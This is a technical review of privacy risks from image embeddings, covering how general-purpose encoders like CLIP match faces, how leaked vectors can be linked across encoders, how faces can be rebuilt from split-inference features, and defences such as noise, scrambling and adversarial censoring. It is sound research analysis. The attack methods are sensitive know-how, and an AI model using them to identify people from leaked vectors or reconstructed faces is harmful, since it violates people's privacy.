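In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested 41 encoders without training a probe. They compared vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, on 3,000 same-person and 3,000 different-person pairs from LFW. At a threshold that let through 1% of the different-person pairs, the best encoder, OpenCLIP-H-14, matched 96.77% of the same-person pairs. This encoder is the "huge" version of OpenCLIP, a public re-creation of CLIP.

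ALIGN, a convolutional encoder also trained with captions, scored 50.67%. Four sizes of DINOv2, a transformer trained on images alone, scored between 25% and 31%. Three sizes of SAM, a transformer that outlines objects, scored about 5%.

Much of the same team then ran a stricter test, with an FMR of 0.01%, in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025). They used photos from WebFace, a very large collection of faces from the web. They drew five separate sets of 10,000 people with five photos each, compared every photo in a set with every other, and averaged the results. CLIP-L, the large version of the original CLIP, accepted 30.86% of same-person pairs, while ArcFace accepted 98.67%.

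George and colleagues also aimed for 0.01%, testing on 80 people from CelebA-20, their subset of CelebA. They first trained a linear probe on 320 other people. CLIP reached 16.4%, DINOv2 4.5% and ArcFace 93.7%.

A general-purpose encoder looks almost like a face recogniser in the LFW result but nearly harmless in the CelebA-20 result. Most of the disagreement comes from differences between the studies in threshold, photos, cropping, encoder size and attacker.

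### Where the gap comes from

Three encoders appear in both of the studies by Sony and colleagues, so we can follow them from the easiest test to the hardest. The figures are TMRs:

| | LFW, 6,000 pairs, 1% FMR | LFW, all pairs, whole photo, 0.01% FMR | LFW, all pairs, tight crop, 0.01% FMR | WebFace, tight crop, 0.01% FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-H-14 | 96.77% | 81.73% | 64.97% | 32.58% |
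| CLIP-L (336-pixel version) | 91.73% | 70.68% | 63.49% | 30.86% |
| BLIP-2 (6.7B version) | 96.27% | 41.92% | 78.85% | 50.21% |
| ArcFace | – | 32.88% | 98.86% | 98.67% |

OpenCLIP can score 97% or 33% depending on the test. Its score falls about 15 points with the stricter threshold, another 17 with the tighter crop and another 32 with the change of collection. The first drop may not be due to the threshold alone, because the two studies also used different pairs.

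A threshold of 1% is lenient partly because an encoder can get much of the way to meeting it using traits that many people share. Seven independent facts that each rule out half of all strangers would be enough for an FMR of 1%, while 0.01% would take 14. In Sony and colleagues' benchmark, simple classifiers predicted gender from CLIP and OpenCLIP vectors with over 98% accuracy, and ethnicity nearly as well. Sex, ethnicity, age and hairstyle probably account for much of the matching accuracy at 1%, but they are not enough at stricter thresholds.

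The change of collection matters even more. LFW consists of news photos, and a few politicians dominate the same-person pairs when researchers use every possible pair. George W. Bush appears in 530 of the 13,233 photos, which produce 140,185 pairs, or 58% of all the same-person pairs in the collection. The LFW figures at 0.01% therefore depend heavily on how well an encoder matches photos of Bush, who often wears a suit and stands at a lectern. By contrast, every person in each WebFace set contributes exactly ten pairs.

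Harder pairs lower the true match rates even at the lenient threshold of 1% FMR. OpenCLIP-H-14 fell from 96.77% to 35.67% when the head poses differed, and to 20.83% when the photos were taken 30 years apart.

In a follow-up, Sony and colleagues measured 86.49% for CLIP-L at the strict 0.01% threshold on IJB-B, a collection of photos and video frames. This is almost three times its WebFace result. IJB-B's standard test compares sets of pictures rather than single ones, which averages out some variation in pose and light. An attacker who holds several vectors of one person could also compare them as a set.

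Some measures almost completely hide the gap between general-purpose encoders and dedicated face models. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (Metz, Hill and O'Toole, 2025) reports the share of LFW pairs that an encoder judges correctly. CLIP-L scored 96.85%, less than three points below a dedicated face model's 99.6%, and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, scored 85.40%. This measure hides the gap because half of the pairs show the same person, whereas almost every comparison in a real search involves a stranger.

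George and colleagues reported a lower figure for CLIP partly because they used a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32, which reached 84.07% on the easiest LFW test, eight points below CLIP-L. Size isn't the only factor, since OpenCLIP's "giant" version did slightly worse than the "huge" one.

Their attacker was also different. The probe learns a matrix W, multiplies both vectors by it, and then takes the cosine similarity:

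score(a, b) = cos(aW, bW).

In the glasses example, W could shrink the number that tracks glasses, so that Ana's two photos would match. An attacker who trains W should therefore do better than one who compares raw vectors. But 320 people is a small sample for learning a matrix with thousands of entries, and a poorly fitted W can worsen results from vectors that already work well. That may have happened to AdaFace, another face-recognition model. On VGGFace2-20, a second set that George and colleagues assembled, it scored only 31.5% when the probe trained on one photo per person, and 66.1% with 16.

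Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised CLIP's TMR on CelebA-20 to between 18% and 27%, depending on the number of training photos. On VGGFace2-20, the neural network never got above 2.4%, although the linear probe had reached 14.1%. The theoretically more powerful probe was therefore not reliably better, and neither probe gives an upper limit on the leak.

An attacker who has photos instead of vectors can also fine-tune the encoder to recognize faces better. *IJCB-AFMFR 2026* (Chettaoui, Ozgur and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams substantially improved CLIP-L's face recognition by fine-tuning it on computer-generated faces, so the attacker doesn't need real photos for training. However, an attacker who has only a leaked vector would need the original photo to compute a new vector with the fine-tuned encoder.

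### Eighty people are too few for an FMR of 0.01%

The CelebA-20 test contains about 6,400 different-person pairs, so a single false match gives an FMR of about 0.016%. The test therefore cannot measure an FMR of 0.01%, which would correspond to 0.64 false matches.

Even if none of the 6,400 different-person pairs passed the threshold, the true FMR could still be as high as about 0.047% at the 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes the pairs are independent, but 80 people form only 3,160 distinct pairs, so the 6,400 pairs reuse the same faces many times. George and colleagues require at least 10,000 different-person pairs before they set a threshold at 0.01%, and use a looser rule when they have fewer.

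Results for the general-purpose encoders vary between analyses and datasets. For CLIP on CelebA-20 with 16 training photos per person, the main results give a TMR of 19.8%, while a separate analysis of nominally the same setting gives 7.3%. On VGGFace2-20 with one training photo per person, DINOv3 scored 9.6% and CLIP 3.5%, which reverses their usual order. The gap between ArcFace and the general-purpose encoders is too large to be due to sampling chance, but a figure such as 16.4% is best read as somewhere between a few percent and 25%.

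The WebFace test doesn't have this problem because each of its five sets contains about 1.25 billion different-person pairs. An FMR of 0.01% therefore corresponds to 125,000 false matches in each set. CLIP-L's result varied by only 0.17 points across the sets. For single, tightly cropped photos, 31% is the more reliable figure, though it comes from a larger encoder than George and colleagues used.

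### One leaked vector, two galleries

Suppose a vector leaks from a photo service that uses CLIP-L. One attacker has an album with a photo of each of 50 people, perhaps the staff of a small office. Another has a gallery with one photo of each of a million people. Both run their photos through the same encoder and look for matches. The expected number of false matches is the FMR times the number of strangers:

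| FMR | CLIP-L TMR | ArcFace TMR | False matches, 50 strangers | False matches, 1 million strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.73% (LFW) | – | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 30.86% (WebFace) | 98.67% (WebFace) | 0.005 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 24.44% (WebFace) | 96.97% (WebFace) | 0.0005 | 10 |

At 1%, the attacker with the album will probably find the right person if that person is in it. But there is a 39% chance that at least one stranger matches. If the person had a 50% chance of being in the album to begin with, slightly fewer than half of all matches would be correct.

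At 0.01%, the attacker misses the right person more than two-thirds of the time, but a match is strong evidence. With the same 50% starting chance, about 97% of matches would be correct. A general-purpose encoder is therefore quite useful to someone who already has a short list of suspects.

In the gallery of a million, the same threshold produces 100 false matches, and most searches don't return the right person at all. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001%, there are still ten false matches. ArcFace would also return ten at that FMR, because the number depends only on the FMR and the gallery size. But it would almost always return the right person too, which leaves room to raise the threshold further.

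Taking the nearest photo as the match works only if the person is in the gallery. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) describe whether the person is enrolled as a crucial question in operational searches.

The results look much more alarming when the person is certain to be among the photos searched. In *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets*, Bhat and Jain (2023) took each of CelebA's 202,599 photos of 10,177 people and searched for the nearest other photo. That photo showed the same person 80.95% of the time with CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder and 87.61% of the time with a popular face-recognition package.

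This seems to conflict with George and colleagues' 16.4% on photos from the same collection. One reason for the difference is that CelebA has about 20 photos per person, so the attacker gets 19 chances at a match instead of one. If each of the 19 photos had an independent 16.4% chance of passing a strict threshold, at least one would pass 97% of the time. Photos of one person aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the calculation shows how much it helps to have more photos of each person. Some of the 19 may also be easier to match because they come from the same event as the query, with the same clothes and lighting.

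Bhat and Jain also searched an index of LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion web pictures, with 1,000 celebrity photos. They report that 728 of the photos returned at least three "valid" results. A result counted as valid if its distance was below a cutoff that would accept 95% of the celebrity's own photos. They didn't check who the results showed, so the experiment doesn't establish that the search found the right people. If every picture in LAION-5B contained a face, even a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 5,850 false matches for each search.

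### Why captions might make faces easier to match

On the LFW benchmark, the CLIP and OpenCLIP encoders scored between 84% and 97% at a false match rate of 1%. Transformers trained on object categories scored between 18% and 41%, and all four DINOv2 encoders fell within that range. SAM scored lowest. Sony and colleagues attribute the difference to training on language, but they didn't test this explanation, and the encoders also differ in size, architecture and training data.

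A plausible reason CLIP's features can match faces is that web captions often name the people in a photo. Suppose CLIP trains on photos of two actresses, both smiling on a red carpet, and each caption names the actress. Training moves each photo's embedding closer to its own caption's embedding and farther from the other caption's, so telling the women apart lowers the loss. Hintersdorf and colleagues showed that CLIP does learn to connect faces with names. Its training therefore unintentionally includes some training in face recognition for people who are often named in captions.

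DINOv2 is trained to produce similar outputs for differently cropped and altered versions of one picture, but not for separate photos of the same person. SAM learns to find the edges of objects, a task that doesn't depend on whose face is in the picture. SAM's low score may also be partly due to how Sony and colleagues used it. They averaged its output over all positions in the picture, which could blur details of the face.

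This explanation is a conjecture, but results on irises give it some support. Sony and colleagues compared infrared photos of eyes collected in Delhi, again at an FMR of 1%. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, had a TMR of 97.55%, the smallest SAM encoder 81.86% and CLIP-L 46.15%. Captions often name a person but almost never describe an iris. Caption-trained encoders lost their advantage where captions couldn't have helped, so their features aren't simply better for everything.

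Other results suggest that training on captions isn't enough to make an encoder good at matching faces. ALIGN was trained on more than a billion captioned pictures, compared with CLIP's 400 million, but matched only half of the LFW pairs. Two versions of BLIP, the caption-trained predecessor of BLIP-2, scored 34% and 46%. LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot that can process images, scored the same as CLIP-L on LFW, but it uses CLIP's image encoder, so its score isn't independent evidence.

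If captions with names cause much of the leak, CLIP may be worse at matching people whose names have never appeared under a photo, and these tests may overstate the risk to private individuals. LFW, CelebA and WebFace consist mostly of public figures, whose named photos are common on the web. In their follow-up, Sony and colleagues made sure that nobody in the WebFace test had been in the face-recognition models' training data, but they did not check this for CLIP. Testing whether CLIP is worse at matching private people would require photos of them.

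### The face or its surroundings

Encoders match LFW photos better when the crop includes what surrounds the face. When the crop widened from the face alone to the whole photo, OpenCLIP-H-14 gained 17 points and CLIP-L gained 7. The wider crop adds ears, hair and shoulders, as well as clothes and background.

With the tight crop, OpenCLIP still accepted 65% of same-person pairs at an FMR of 0.01%, about four-fifths of its rate with the whole photo, so matching doesn't necessarily depend mainly on the surroundings. BLIP-2 did better with the tight crop than with the whole photo, so surroundings can also make matching worse. ArcFace's drop from 98.86% with the tight crop to 32.88% with the whole photo is weak evidence about context, because ArcFace learned from aligned, tightly cropped faces and the whole photo is the wrong kind of input for it.

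George and colleagues tried to separate face from context more directly. They cropped each photo so that the face took up a third of it, then blurred either the face or a ring around it with the same area. If s is the similarity of two photos of one person, the face importance index is

FII = (s − s with faces blurred) − (s − s with rings blurred).

Suppose s is 0.8, and it falls to 0.3 when the faces are blurred and to 0.7 when the rings are blurred. The index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the face matters more. The index was positive for face-recognition models and close to zero for CLIP, DINOv2 and the other general-purpose encoders, meaning that the face and the ring mattered about equally to the general-purpose encoders.

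The ring, however, is a poor stand-in for background. It starts at the edge of an ellipse drawn around the eyes, nose and mouth, so it mostly covers the rest of the head, such as hair, ears and jaw. Those parts also belong to the person, and some change slowly. An index near zero shows that the encoder doesn't concentrate on the centre of the face, but not that it matches people by the background.

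In another test, George and colleagues compared each photo with a second photo of the same person in a different setting, and with a copy of the original in which software had swapped in someone else's face. They gradually revealed the background and recorded when the encoder rated the copy as more similar to the original than the second photo was. General-purpose encoders did so almost as soon as the background began to appear, while face-recognition models kept rating the second photo of the same person as more similar.

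This test is very demanding because the copy has the same hair, clothes, pose and lighting as the original, and differs only in the face. An encoder could contain a lot of information about identity and still place the copy closer to the original, just as plain distance matched Ana to Ben in the glasses example. The result still shows that someone who searches by plain similarity will often get the right scene with the wrong person.

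On IJB-B, whose faces come already cropped, Sony and colleagues added BLIP-2's similarity score to AdaFace's, which raised the TMR at an FMR of one in a million from 72.64% to 83.31%. They infer that BLIP-2 captures cues that AdaFace misses. But ArcFace alone reached 81.27%. Adding BLIP-2 raised that by only 1.4 points, and adding CLIP-L instead lowered it slightly. Any cues that general-purpose encoders capture beyond the face therefore add little to a good face-recognition model.

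### Matching vectors from different encoders

So far the attacker has used the same encoder as the company that lost the vectors. Vectors from two different encoders can't be compared directly, even if both describe the same photo. Suppose one encoder gives Ana the vector (2, 1), and another has the same two features in a different order and with one sign reversed, so that Ana becomes (−1, 2). The cosine similarity of the two vectors is zero. But a quarter turn takes every vector of the first encoder to its counterpart in the second:

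(x, y) → (−y, x).

Anyone who works out this rotation can match the two databases.

Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such simple maps exist between real encoders. They ran the same face photos through two encoders and stored the vectors in matrices X and Y, one row per photo. After subtracting the average row from each matrix, they found the matrix W that minimizes ‖XW − Y‖². In one version W had to be a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and in another it could also stretch and shear. They fitted W on 70% of the people and tested it on the other 30%.

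With the rotation, they got these results on LFW:

| From → to | Rank-1 before | Rank-1 after | TMR at 1% FMR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace → AdaFace | 0.20% | 99.62% | 96.73% |
| BLIP-2 → LLaVA | 0.08% | 98.59% | 93.42% |
| CLIP → ALIGN | 0.17% | 87.16% | 53.64% |
| DINOv2 → ViT (object classifier) | 0.70% | 85.36% | 19.11% |
| SAM → InternVL3 | 0.68% | 6.66% | 4.66% |

When W could also stretch and shear, SAM's rank-1 accuracy rose to 46.18%, but its TMR only to 9.73%.

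The rank-1 figures probably overstate how well the method matches people. Rubab and colleagues define the gallery as the second encoder's vectors for all the test photos, apparently including the query photo itself. The search may then succeed by finding the same photo rather than another photo of the same person. The LFW figures also suggest that the gallery includes the query photo. Nearly a third of LFW's photos show someone who appears only once, so rank-1 accuracy could hardly exceed 99% unless the query photo was in the gallery or the researchers had left those people out. Including the query photo would also explain how DINOv2 can have a rank-1 accuracy of 85% and a TMR of 19%.

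Finding the same photo in two databases is still a form of linkage. If someone uses one portrait on a dating site and a professional network, their two accounts could be linked even if the companies use different encoders and neither leaks a picture. Replacing the encoder after a breach is therefore weaker protection than it might seem. Rubab and colleagues make this argument against earlier work that treated the incompatibility of separately trained face-recognition models as a safeguard.

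The attacker needs vectors from both encoders for the same photos, but a small number of photos can be enough. *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021) fitted such maps between pairs of face-recognition CNNs using as few as a hundred photos.

The map also works less well on photos that differ from those used to fit it. Rubab and colleagues fitted it on frontal portraits and then applied it to LFW's news photos. General-purpose encoders averaged 39% rank-1 accuracy on the news photos, compared with 73% on new portraits of the same kind as the originals. Pairs of face-recognition models still averaged 95% on the news photos.

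Strict thresholds limit the method further. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the true match rate was below 15% for most pairs of general-purpose encoders. An attacker using this threshold to search the gallery of a million people would get about 1,000 false matches and usually miss the right person.

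## Rebuilding faces from features sent to a server

A large network can be too slow for a phone, and sending photos to a faster server exposes them. In split inference, the phone runs the first layers and sends their output to the server, which runs the rest and returns the answer. This output consists of features from the middle of the network, which can contain far more of the picture than a final vector does. People still often treat split inference as a privacy measure because the server never receives the photo itself.

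### A gender classifier split in two

*A Hybrid Deep Learning Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Mobile Analytics* (Osia, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system of this kind. It splits a gender classifier based on VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN, after one of its last three convolutional layers. The features sent to the server were meant to reveal the person's gender but not their identity.

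Splitting the network was not enough. When the researchers trained a decoder to rebuild pictures from the features, it mostly recovered the original photos. They therefore fine-tuned the classifier on pairs of photos before splitting it, with an extra loss on the features z₁ and z₂ of each pair:

L = ‖z₁ − z₂‖² if both people have the same gender,

L = max(0, m − ‖z₁ − z₂‖)² if they don't.

With a margin m of 10, two women whose vectors are 3 apart add 9 to the loss, and a woman and a man whose vectors are 6 apart add 16. Training therefore pulls the women's vectors towards one point and the men's towards another, about 10 away. The phone then compresses the features to between four and eight numbers and adds random noise, which can hide the remaining differences within each group. Noise of about 1 would hide a difference of 0.1 between two women without moving either vector near the men's.

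With the network split after the last convolutional layer, fine-tuning lowered gender accuracy on LFW only slightly, from 94.0% to 93.5%, and compressing the features to four numbers lowered it to 93.3%. To test whether the features revealed identity, Osia and colleagues froze the fine-tuned layers and trained new layers on top of them to identify which of 100 celebrities was pictured. Even without compression or noise, this attack was right only 2.3% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

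The features may still have contained identity information despite the low figure. Fine-tuning shrinks the differences between people, but an attacker might be able to magnify them again. Yang and colleagues did this when they recovered ten categories from what looked like five merged clusters. Adding noise helps because magnifying the features also magnifies the noise.

Emotion recognition was harder to protect. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Inference for Rich User Data on The Cloud* (Osia, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2017), a smaller network recognised seven emotions with 40% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 38% after fine-tuning and to 32% after the features were compressed to ten numbers. With only 431 test photos, the first drop could be due to chance, but the second probably isn't.

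Osia and colleagues also proposed a privacy measure that counts near misses, since a person is hardly safe if the attacker's second guess is right. For each noisy vector, they estimate how likely each of K people is to have produced it, then note the rank of the right person. Privacy is the average over N vectors:

privacy = (1/N) Σᵢ rankᵢ / K.

With 100 people, perfect identification scores 0.01 and random guessing scores 0.505 on average. But the average can hide serious leaks. If the attacker always ranked the correct identity first for 50 people and last for the other 50, the score would also be 0.505, even though the first 50 would have no privacy.

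### Two ways to invert features

Inversion attacks reconstruct the input picture from its features. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) divides them into those that optimise a picture and those that train a decoder.

In the first type, the attacker starts with an arbitrary picture x, runs it through the encoder E, and compares the result with the intercepted features z. They then adjust the pixels to reduce the difference, and repeat:

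x′ = argminₓ ‖E(x) − z‖² + λR(x).

The term R(x) penalises unnatural pictures, and λ sets its weight. Early attacks used total variation for R(x), which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. The attacker normally needs the encoder's weights to calculate how each pixel should change.

In the second type, the attacker runs their own photos through the encoder and trains a decoder D to reverse the process:

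minimise the average of ‖D(E(x)) − x‖² over the photos.

Training a decoder to rebuild faces from features takes only query access, and the trained decoder can invert each new set of features in a single pass. However, its images are blurry because, as Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, a decoder trained this way outputs roughly the average of all the pictures that fit the features. Suppose the features don't show whether a woman has a mole, and half of the women with such features have one. The decoder lowers its expected error by drawing a faint smudge, which is wrong whether or not she has a mole.

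### Why early layers give more away

The activation maps of an early convolutional layer are arranged like the photo, so they show where in the photo each filter's pattern appears. Pooling a whole map into one average removes that information. A 2-by-2 map with a 9 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere has an average of 2.25, and so does one with the 9 in the bottom right.

The amount of data also shrinks by the end of the network. A 224 by 224 pixel photo contains 150,528 numbers. The first stage of ResNet-50 turns these into 802,816 numbers, more than five times as many, so little has to be discarded. The final pooled vector contains only 2,048 numbers.

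In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) inverted ResNet-50 features from four depths. They trained on 4,096 ImageNet photos and tested on 1,000 others. To judge the results, they had ResNet-50 classify the rebuilt pictures. They also had a chatbot describe each original and its reconstruction and decide whether the main object was the same.

| Features taken from | Numbers per 224 × 224 photo | Correctly classified after rebuilding | Same main object according to the chatbot |
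|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 802,816 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Stage 2 | 401,408 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Stage 3 | 200,704 | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| Stage 4 | 100,352 | 36.8% | 18.0% |

The reconstructions hardly get worse until the last stage, so a company that splits ResNet-50 halfway through gains almost no protection against this attack. Stage 4 is still a 7-by-7 grid, so the table doesn't show how well the attack would work on the pooled vector. The attack also needs few examples. Trained on only 128 photos, it produced pictures from stage 4 that ResNet-50 classified correctly 27.7% of the time.

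### Diffusion models and invented detail

Recent attacks use image generators to avoid blur. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures step by step, so it can supply detail that the features lack. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses one in place of the penalty R(x). At each step, the attack estimates the finished picture, runs it through the encoder, and steers the generator towards a picture whose features match those sent to the server.

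Structural similarity measures how closely a reconstructed picture matches the original, with 1 meaning the two are identical. On features from CLIP's version of ResNet-50, the attack using a diffusion model scored 0.93 after the first block of layers and 0.52 after the fifth. An older attack without a diffusion model scored 0.98 and 0.44. The diffusion model is thus most useful when the features have lost information. These figures come from only 30 pictures, ten of them faces.

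Perera and colleagues use a related technique called flow matching. Their method first predicts a blurry version of the picture and how uncertain each part of it is. It then draws a random starting point from that range and moves it towards a realistic picture, guided throughout by the features. For features from ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, CLIP gave the rebuilt picture the same label as the original 80.6% of the time. Removing the randomness from the starting point made the pictures match the originals more closely pixel by pixel but look less like them.

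Sharper pictures can mislead an attacker who is trying to identify someone. In the mole example, a generator would draw either a clear mole or clear skin and be wrong about half the time, and nothing in the picture would show that it was a guess. The same could happen with the shape of a nose. The only way to find out whether a rebuilt face shows the right person is to test it with a face-recognition model, and Lei, Ren, Perera and their colleagues did not do this. *DecoyFace* (2026), which proposes a defence for split face recognition, cites the Lei and Ren studies among its evidence that intermediate features are enough to recover identifiable faces. This seems likely for early layers, where the reconstructions are nearly exact, but is less certain for later ones.

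### What a failed inversion proves

George and colleagues did test for identity, but they ran their four attacks on final vectors. DiffMI and ALSUV search an image generator for a face whose vector matches the target, Vec2Face trains a generator to produce such a face, and Bob calculates one from the target's similarity to 99 reference faces. The researchers then checked whether ArcFace and AdaFace matched the rebuilt face to the person in the original photo.

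Between 67% and 100% of the reconstructions from ArcFace vectors passed, depending on the attack. DiffMI almost never succeeded on vectors from CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD (a CNN for finding copied pictures). George and colleagues say that the other three attacks reached "only low single digits" on these vectors, but the detailed results range from 1% to 9%.

Some of these successes may be due to chance. The researchers set the threshold where the false match rate equals the share of same-person pairs wrongly rejected. If both were 5%, about 5% of random faces would pass, and a success rate of 9% would be only slightly better than chance. The lenient threshold also inflates the success rates of attacks on ArcFace, as does the choice of evaluation models. The reported rates average the results from both models, so faces built to match ArcFace's vectors were apparently tested partly with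 ArcFace itself.

The gap between ArcFace and the general-purpose encoders is still large, but part of it may come from the attacks. Bob uses the same decoder, built for ArcFace vectors, for every encoder. This decoder would probably fail on CLIP vectors even if they described the face perfectly. ALSUV stopped after 100 steps per face, and more steps might have helped.

The quality of a reconstruction can depend heavily on the generator. Lei and colleagues repeated their attack on a transformer version of CLIP, using a diffusion model trained only on photos of bedrooms. Structural similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.40 with features from the last layer, but changed little with features from the start of the network. The last-layer features contained the same information whichever generator was used, so someone who tried only the bedroom model would have underestimated the leak.

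An attack can only show a minimum amount of leakage, so a failed attack does not rule out a larger leak, as George and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker also may not need a picture to identify someone. In the glasses example, one number separates Ana from Ben, but nobody could draw either face from it. Similarly, George and colleagues' linear probe could match some CLIP vectors of the same person without rebuilding a face, even at a much stricter threshold than the one in the inversion test.

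Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, also show that leaked embeddings can reveal a picture's content without a faithful reconstruction of the picture. They fit a linear map from the leaked embeddings to those of an encoder they control, look up the nearest descriptive phrases, and use a language model to turn the phrases into a caption. This method recovers objects and the relations between them from the embeddings of several commercial and public encoders. They did not test whether it reveals who is in the photo.

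### Measuring identity along one pipeline

In *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026) measured how well an attacker can identify someone at successive points in an eye-tracking system. The system's camera has a patterned mask instead of a lens, so its raw pictures look like meaningless blur. Vimalkanth and Mitra simulated these pictures from ordinary photos of eyes. A transformer encoder then turned each picture into features, which the system used to estimate gaze direction.

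At each point, they trained a probe on 75 frames from each of 36 people and tested it on 25 other frames of the same people. Random guessing would identify the right person 2.8% of the time.

| What the attacker obtains | Size | Identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary eye photo | 3,072 numbers | 97.7% |
| Simulated lensless picture | 3,072 numbers | 96.7% |
| Encoder's features | 192 numbers | 94.3% |
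| The same features, compressed by PCA | 8 numbers | 93.2% |
| Bottleneck trained on the same encoder | 8 numbers | 91.8% |
| Bottleneck of a separately trained model | 8 numbers | 78.6% |
| Estimated gaze direction | 3 numbers | 72.6% |
| Gaze direction rounded to a grid | 1 of 128 cells | 38.1% |

A bottleneck is a narrow layer that passes only a few numbers to later layers. The results of the three eight-number versions differ by almost 15 points, so the number of features is a poor guide to privacy. The separately trained model leaked less without being worse at its task. Its estimates were off by an average of 6.9 degrees, compared with 7.1 for the 192 features and 13.9 for the bottleneck trained on the same encoder. Two more training runs of the separate model gave similar identification rates of 75.4% and 78.5%.

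Rounding was the best bargain. It nearly halved identification and increased the average gaze error by only 0.3 degrees.

However, it isn't clear that the probes recognised people by their eyes. Six numbers that describe only the position and brightness of the eye photo were enough to identify the right person 95.5% of the time. All of a person's frames may come from one recording, during which the headset stayed in roughly the same place, so a probe could learn how the headset sat on each person. Vimalkanth and Mitra subtracted the linear effect of the six numbers from the lensless pictures, and accuracy fell only to 95.1%. But the subtraction leaves any nonlinear effects and other traces of the recording in place.

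The gaze results have the same problem. Half of the people looked at no more than two of the 128 grid cells, so the attacker may have learned only where each person was looking at the time. With the largest possible time gap between training and test frames, accuracy on the lensless pictures fell to 91.5%. Only a second recording on another day could show how much accuracy would remain after people took the headset off and put it back on.

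The audit shows that someone could link data within one session, which is still a leak, but it can't show that the same features would identify a person a week later.

### What noise and pruning cost

A defence can alter the features before the phone sends them. Perera and colleagues tested DISCO, which removes channels (activation maps) that a trained filter selects as sensitive, and ordinary JPEG compression, which people use to save bandwidth. They trained their attack on the altered features. To measure the result, they checked how well a separate model could find and outline objects in the rebuilt pictures:

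| Features sent | Change in ConvNeXt's accuracy | Outlining score on rebuilt pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 65.9% |
| DISCO | −2.0 points | 60.2% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | −0.8 points | 37.7% |

At these settings, compression hampered the attack more than the purpose-built defence did, and it reduced accuracy less. Stronger DISCO settings might protect better, but would probably reduce accuracy further.

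The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. Lei and colleagues' attack failed at first against a strong version of DISCO, with a structural similarity of 0.08, because it also tried to match the channels DISCO had removed. The removed channels had unusually small values, so the researchers changed the attack to ignore such channels, and similarity rose to 0.46.

Noise offers similarly limited protection. Ren and colleagues combined it with NoPeek, a training method that makes features depend less on the input picture. ResNet-50 still correctly classified 62.2% of the pictures rebuilt from stage 1 features, compared with 71.3% without the defence.

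In *XNN* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a second network learns what noise to add to face features so that an attacker's recogniser fails, while the server's recogniser learns to work despite the noise. This is a form of adversarial training, the subject of the next section. With the noise, the share of CelebA faces the attacker identified fell from 78.6% to 21.0%, and the server's accuracy rose from 70.5% to 73.2%.

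### Scrambling and encryption

Liu and colleagues got a much stronger result by scrambling features with a secret key. Their main method lets an organisation train a face recogniser on someone else's server. Before sending the features, the organisation shuffles the patches of each picture and multiplies the features by a random matrix. It keeps the patch order and the matrix secret, so the server trains on the scrambled features without the key.

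Recognition accuracy on CelebA fell from 67.8% to 65.0%. An attacker who knew the method but not the key trained a recogniser on features scrambled with constantly changing keys. It identified only about 0.2% of the faces, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 people.

The protection depends entirely on the key. If an attacker obtained some of the original features along with their scrambled versions, they might be able to solve for the matrix, much as Rubab and colleagues found maps between encoders. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have broken two earlier scrambling schemes. One was InstaHide, which mixes pictures and randomly flips the signs of pixel values. The other was NeuraCrypt, which scrambles pictures with a secret network, though researchers broke it in an easier test where the attacker had the original data. Another drawback of the method is that a recogniser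 trained with one key doesn't work with another, so each organisation needs its own.

Transformers allow a kind of scrambling that takes less computation. They process a picture as a set of patches, and the order of the patches' features doesn't matter for classification, so a phone can shuffle them before sending them without losing accuracy. Lei and colleagues trained a small network to guess where each patch had been. It was exactly right 21.4% of the time and usually close otherwise, and some of the pictures they rebuilt still showed key visual features of the originals.

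Ordinary encryption protects features on their way to the server, but the server has to decrypt them before it can use them. Homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate with the encrypted features directly. Both the features and the answer stay encrypted, so the server has no readable features to invert. However, this requires more computation. In 2017, Osia and colleagues cited a system that took 250 seconds on a PC and required changes to the network. They also mentioned two faster approaches, which researchers had tried only on simple networks. The 250-second figure is too old to show how long the calculation would take today.

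A phone can also run the whole network and send only the answer, or nothing. When Osia and colleagues tried this with their gender classifier on a Nexus 6P, it used 218% more memory than the split version and took 534% longer to load. That phone is now about a decade old, and the full classifier may no longer be a burden on a current one.

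## Training an encoder to hide identity

Censoring means training an encoder so that its features still serve a task but hide a chosen attribute, here the person's identity. Two of the split-inference defences did something similar. Osia and colleagues pulled the vectors of people of the same gender closer together, and Liu and colleagues trained a noise generator against a face recogniser. If censoring worked well, a company could store features for recognising expressions without also storing a way to recognise people. But it is hard to tell whether identity is gone or the test was too weak to detect it.

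### A game between an encoder and an adversary

The most common method adds a second classifier, the adversary D, to the encoder E and the task classifier C. From the features z of a photo x, C predicts the task label y and D guesses the person's identity s. Song and Shmatikov write the objective as

min over E and C, max over D, of 𝔼[γ log p(s | z) − log p(y | z)].

Here p(s | z) is the probability D gives to the right person, p(y | z) is the probability C gives to the right label, and 𝔼 is the average over the training photos. The weight γ sets how much hiding identity counts compared with doing the task.

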